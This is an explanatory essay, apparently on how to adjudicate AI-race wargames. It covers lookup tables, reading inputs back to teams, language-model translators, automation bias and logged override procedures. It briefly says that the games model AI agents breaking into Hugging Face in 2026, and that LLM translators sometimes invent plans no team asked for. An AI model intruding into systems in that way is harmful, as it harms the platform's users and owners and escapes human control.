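A faster program would save almost no time, because a small spreadsheet recalculates at once and even the climate simulation C-ROADS takes about a second. The adjudicator's slowest step is translating the moves into the model's terms, because people have to settle what each move means. An adjudicator with five minutes for eight moves has less than 40 seconds for each. A dispute over whether training an AI to follow instructions counts as safety work could easily use up the time for several moves.

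A slow model changes the balance, because a ten-minute run would take up a third of the round unless the adjudicator could start it while the players were still talking. Turnitsa, writing for CSIAC, a US defence information centre, notes that the people who can run a wargame usually can't also operate the simulation software, so the organisers need extra staff.

Even with a simple spreadsheet, a second person helps, because one person can enter the first team's move while the other listens to the second team. This may save more time than any change to the model.

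### Doing the work before the round

The US Naval War College's tables of combat odds, which experts agree on before a game, also save time during play. Compton and colleagues explain that adjudicators can look up the odds when a common engagement comes up, such as submarines against mines. A simulation used to help fill in a table can run all night without delaying play.

The designer of an AI exercise can make a lookup table from the two-line spreadsheet. Each cell below gives a company's gain in effective compute over one turn, in orders of magnitude.

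| Research computers kept on capabilities | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 75 per cent | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 50 per cent | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 25 per cent | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The adjudicator finds the cell and adds the number to the company's total. A company that keeps 60 per cent of its computers on capabilities falls between two rows, but using the 50 per cent row in the first turn changes its effective compute by only about 2 per cent. The table also fits on a card, so players can have their own copy and check the result.

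However, lookup tables grow quickly. If each input has four possible values, a table with two inputs needs 16 cells and a table with six needs 4,096. A table therefore suits the few moves that the designer expects in every game. Thefts and treaties need their own tables or a spreadsheet.

A slower model can run while the players talk. Suppose three companies can each either keep racing or move half of their computers to safety work. That makes eight combinations, which at one minute each can all be run within the 14 minutes of discussion. If a team does something else, the adjudicator can start from the nearest case. Longer runs can be left until lunch if nobody needs the results sooner.

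Players can also do some of the translation themselves. Turnitsa describes a design from the Georgia Tech Research Institute in which a phone or tablet reads codes on the game pieces, so the referee doesn't have to type in the situation. A cheaper version for an AI exercise would give each company ten counters representing its research computers and a board with squares for capabilities and safety. A team enters its move by placing its counters, for example five on each square. To do so, it has to decide whether work on following instructions counts as capabilities or safety, which takes up its own discussion time instead of the adjudicator's.

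### Language models as translators

Players describe other moves in sentences, which a language model can turn into model inputs. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has built GenWar, which does this for AFSIM, a detailed military simulation. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up an AFSIM scenario. One APL manager said she had trained for a week and still couldn't do anything in AFSIM. With GenWar, users describe in plain English what they want to simulate, and the language model produces the inputs in minutes.

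APL planned to open a GenWar lab in 2026. Military Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) reported that players there would be able to interact directly with the computer models behind a tabletop exercise, which normally only specialists do.

GenWar saves time mostly in preparation. A takeoff spreadsheet has so few inputs that a person can fill it in within seconds, so a translator that takes several minutes would be no faster than the adjudicator. A translator would be more useful in a game where teams submit long written orders.

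A language model can also make things up, and a physics-based simulation catches only the errors that are physically impossible. Johns Hopkins APL says its simulation rejects nonsensical inputs, such as an order that lands 16 aircraft on the moon, and its *Generative Wargaming* promises users "traceable, physics-based adjudication". But suppose a company has a fifth of its research computers on safety work and the rest on capabilities, and announces that it is "halving safety". The correct input is 0.9, the new share on capabilities. If the language model reads the order as moving half of the computers to safety, it enters 0.5. The spreadsheet accepts either number, so the misreading slows down a company that meant to speed up.

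A translator could also invent plans, as the language models in Hogan and Brennen's games sometimes did, and enter an input that no team had asked for. Even a translator that reads 95 per cent of moves correctly would misread about three in a game of eight rounds with eight moves each.

A quick check by the adjudicator may not catch errors. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors, but at least two got through. In one, Russia offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that it doesn't sell to Poland. In the other, Russia declared a safety zone under a maritime convention that doesn't provide for such zones. The Latvian attaché noticed the second error during play.

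Players know their own moves best, so the adjudicator can read each input back to the team before running the model: "You now have 90 per cent of your research computers on capabilities, starting on the first day. Is that right?" At ten seconds a move, this takes less than a minute and a half per round. It is probably the quickest safeguard available, and it works just as well when a person translates the moves into inputs.

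### What players need to challenge a result

Contestability is the practical ability to question a result and have it changed for a good reason. Besides being told that objections are welcome, players need to see the inputs the adjudicator used and know which assumption affected the result most. They also need the standing to object, even if they are the most junior people in the room. Someone present has to be able to change the result before the next round begins. If the only person who understands the spreadsheet is absent, the result may stand even after a player has shown good reason to change it.

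Suppose a company has moved half of its research computers to safety work, and the adjudicator tells its players that they are 12 days behind their rival. If a player asks why, the adjudicator can answer by changing one input at a time and rerunning the spreadsheet.

| What changes | Days behind after the first turn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| A fifth of the moved computers still improve capabilities | 9 |
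| The company moves the computers halfway through the turn | 5 |
| Software progress falls in proportion to the computers | 20 |
| Software has the larger share of growth that METR assumes | 17 |

The first two changes concern what the team did, and the team can settle them in a sentence. The other two concern how research works. The table shows that the most important assumption is how much software progress depends on computers, so that is the most useful one for a team to dispute.

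No single change in the table produces the free adjudicator's "about six weeks". The company would fall about six and a half weeks behind if its whole rate of progress halved, including the gains from buying more and better chips. Anyone defending the six-week estimate would therefore have to explain why safety research slows chip purchases. A designer can set up these alternatives before the event so the adjudicator can show them in a few seconds.

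A written explanation from a language model is a poor substitute. In Wolfe's exercise, the AI had to explain each decision in two or three sentences, but it tended to describe what the move achieved rather than why it chose that move over the alternatives. Experts thought this made the AI less credible. A language model asked to explain the 12 days could likewise write a sensible paragraph that has little to do with the calculation.

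Wargamers have a rule of thumb that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost. Epstein (2026) repeats the rule in *Thumb on the scale* but could not trace it to a published source and did not test it. The rule sounds right, although players who understand a result may also be more likely to spot what is wrong with it.

Each explanation of how a result came about makes it easier for players to "beat the machine", as Compton and colleagues put it. In the spreadsheet, a company that puts half its computers on safety for four turns keeps 71 per cent of its software progress in each, before any feedback from better AI, while a company that spends two turns entirely on safety and two entirely on capabilities averages only 50 per cent. A team that notices this will spread its safety work evenly, even if a real laboratory would do better to concentrate it. When a team challenges a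 result, the adjudicator can guard against such tactics by asking whether it would accept the same change for its rivals, because a team that only wants a better number will often then withdraw the challenge.

### Accepting the computer's answer

Players can only challenge a result if they doubt it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer with less scrutiny than a person's. According to Compton and colleagues, people question a human adjudicator who rules on whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile attack but often accept the same ruling from a model. They cite no experiment, so this is an opinion based on their experience with wargames.

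Organisers could easily test whether players are less likely to challenge a ruling from a spreadsheet than one from an expert. They could give every group the same mistaken ruling, and tell half the groups that it came from a spreadsheet and the other half that it came from an expert. If fewer players objected when told it came from a spreadsheet, the organisers would know that the problem was real and roughly how large it was.

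In a related experiment, Epstein used AI systems as the adjudicators. He took records of nine scripted games about the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In these games, a player proposes an action and states its odds of success, the adjudicator sets a target, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the 378 actions and the die rolls the same and changed only the adjudicator.

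In one version of the experiment, the rulebook supplied a target and the AI could adjust it if the player's argument justified that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro left the target unchanged in 92.9 per cent of rulings, while Anthropic's Opus 5 did so in 16.4 per cent. Both had the same instructions, so permission to depart from a computed result is a poor predictor of how often an adjudicator will do so. The experiment doesn't show that people would behave the same way, and it had no correct answers, so Gemini wasn't necessarily wrong to change the target less often.

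The experiment also suggests that AI adjudicators won't point out their own doubtful rulings. Epstein gave each of the four AI systems on a panel the option of answering "not sure", and none used it in 1,511 rulings. The amount of disagreement within the panel also did not predict which rulings would differ from the rulebook's.

An organiser can test whether human adjudicators notice mistakes by deliberately entering a wrong number during a rehearsal. For example, if someone types 0.05 instead of 0.5 for the share of the company's computers used for capabilities work, the spreadsheet puts the company about a month behind instead of 12 days. A month sounds plausible enough to announce. If nobody at the rehearsal questions the result, the organiser should make reading back the inputs compulsory.

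### When the game master runs out of time

Some players have the opposite complaint, that a human adjudicator has too little time to get things right. One player took part in an AI Futures Project exercise that lasted more than six hours and another AI game that lasted an hour and a half, and thought the shorter game might have taught about as much. In both games, the player wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but the results seemed limited by the time the game master had to make quick, ad-hoc calls.

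*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a proposal by a game designer, describes a similar problem in The Endgame, an AI game for about 40 players. The game has no model of resources, so a team playing OpenAI can declare that it is releasing a new AI. Only the players' restraint and the game master's discretion limit what anyone can do. Players couldn't tell in advance whether they could build chip factories in Texas, or whether they could also do something else that turn. The proposal would limit moves with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. Players could then work out which moves they have the resources for without asking the game master.

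A takeoff model wouldn't fully satisfy the player who complained, because it often has no input for a creative strategy. It would help indirectly by giving the adjudicator more time to consider those strategies. Suppose an adjudicator has ten minutes to rule on eight moves, or 75 seconds for each. If a lookup table settles five of them in 20 seconds each, the remaining three get almost three minutes each. A team that tries to persuade its rival's engineers to strike would then get a more careful ruling, even though the model has no input for strikes.

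### Agreeing on overrides before the event

Eventually, a computed result will be wrong and the adjudicator will want to replace it. The US Army prepared for this in a simulated military landing in March 2011, which involved 496 people, linked five computer simulations and lasted more than two weeks. In *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication*, Yanoschik (2011) explains how the organisers decided when people could overrule the computers. He worked at the Army laboratory that developed the procedure.

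Yanoschik argues that overriding a simulation should never be a spontaneous decision. If staff improvise, they treat similar cases differently, and participants lose confidence in the model. One side may gain an unfair advantage, or appear to. An override can also corrupt the data. For example, if ten tanks are destroyed and the staff restore four that are later destroyed again, the computer may record 14 losses. Staff also have to correct an error before other events build on it, which is easier if they have already decided what to do.

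His procedure starts with a list of things likely to go wrong, such as a pistol shot that destroys a tank, and a standard correction for each. A team then rules on players' requests for corrections. It includes representatives of both sides, someone who understands the software, an analyst, a recorder, and a leader who knows the real equipment. The player fills in a slip with the time, the units involved and the change requested, and the recorder logs the request and the decision. The team reviews its decisions after each day's play, but it can't change the rules mid-event without consulting everyone affected.

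Including both sides turned out to be important. In one experiment at the laboratory, a player asked for 15 soldiers back because an enemy "appeared out of nowhere" and started shooting. The other side explained that its soldier had spent about four hours creeping into position unseen. The simulation was right, and the player had been surprised the way real soldiers are. A team playing an AI company may likewise be understandably shocked to find itself six months behind, yet have no good reason to object.

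Other requests were easier to grant. One helicopter crashed because its operator had left the desk during a tornado warning, and according to the log, the correction came 22 minutes after the crash. That was fast for an event of this size, but it would take up most of a 30-minute round, so an AI exercise needs a much shorter version of the procedure.

The Army's version also had problems. As players got to know the system, they skipped the slips' normal route and argued their case in the control room, where they might see information about the enemy. Many slips were incomplete or made no sense. The staff told those directly involved about each decision but had no way of informing everyone else. If the staff restored an air defence system, other pilots might still believe it was gone.

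Yanoschik concludes that the procedure worked, but he had no similar event without the procedure to compare it with. He also allows an exception that fits poorly with his rule against changing outcomes to influence the results. If one side fairly destroys an enemy unit, the experiment's director may bring it back because the experiment needs an enemy to study. Organisers of an AI exercise could face the same temptation if a treaty in the second turn stopped AI progress and left the players with nothing to do. An organiser who restarts the race should say openly that this was done for the sake of the exercise, and log the change separately from corrections of the model's mistakes.

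### An override from request to log

Suppose the organisers of an AI exercise allow each team one challenge of up to three minutes in the whole game. Four teams can then use at most 12 minutes in total, instead of 12 minutes every round. Correcting a misread input doesn't count as a challenge, because the adjudicator should fix that anyway. The organisers also announce that a team making a challenge has to name something that happened in the game, or something known about the real world, that the spreadsheet leaves out or gets wrong. A team can't challenge a result just because it expected to be further ahead.

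In the second turn, with d = 1, one company races while the other keeps half of its research computers on safety work. The spreadsheet puts the second company 25 days behind. Its spokesperson objects that the racing company published its new training method early in the turn, to impress the government, and that her company had time to use it. This is a good reason to challenge the result, because the spreadsheet doesn't account for companies learning from each other's research. The racing company gets 30 seconds to reply and says that it left important details out of the publication. The adjudicator halves the 25-day gap.

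| Log entry | What the adjudicator writes |
|---|---|
| Computed result | Turn 2: the company is at 0.48, which is 25 days behind |
| Asked by | The company's spokesperson |
| Reason | Its rival published a training method, and the spreadsheet has no input for this |
| Rival's answer | The publication left out important details |
| Decision | Close half of the gap; the company is now at 0.52, which is 12 days behind |
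| Applies to | Any company whose rival publishes a training method |
| Time used | Three minutes |

The adjudicator then tells every team about the new rule, but not the two companies' exact positions. If the teams didn't know the rule, another company might publish its methods in the next turn without realizing that doing so now helps its rivals.

The override matters more as the game goes on. If the two companies continue as before, the second finishes the year about six weeks behind instead of seven and a half. Another adjudicator might have rejected the request or closed the whole gap, so the delay at the end of the year could have been between about four and seven and a half weeks. The spreadsheet still gives the same output for the same input, but the result now also depends on the adjudicator.

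Rulings stay mostly reproducible if the log records the rule as well as the number. For example, if the organisers later replay the game with the second company racing in the first turn, that company would be only 0.04 orders of magnitude behind after the second turn. If the log recorded only "add 0.04", the replay would close almost the entire gap. The rule "close half of the gap" would add 0.02, which is presumably what the adjudicator would have done.

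Epstein's experiment gives some idea of how much reproducibility is lost when adjudicators use their judgement. When he reran the same AI adjudicator on the same actions and die rolls, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed if it started from the rulebook's target, and 14 to 16 per cent changed if it set the target itself. In a game with 64 rulings, that would be two to four different outcomes in the first case and nine or ten in the second. No outcomes changed under the fixed rules. Human adjudicators might be more or less consistent than the AI. The study is also a preprint, covers only nine games, and comes from the organisation that built the exercise.

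These changes are easy to miss in the totals. The panel of four AI systems reached a different outcome from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but the number of successes rose by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out. An organiser who checks only whether AI's overall pace of progress was reasonable could similarly miss an override that moved one company ahead of another.

Conclusions that depend on a few rulings are the most fragile. One of the exercise's published findings was about whether a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. It rested on 15 rulings across the nine games, and the number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein ran an adjudicator again. Another finding rested on 190 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed in only one repeat run, by one game. The organisers of the AI exercise should replay the log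 without the override before reporting that a year of safety work delayed the company by only six weeks. Without the override, the delay is seven and a half weeks.
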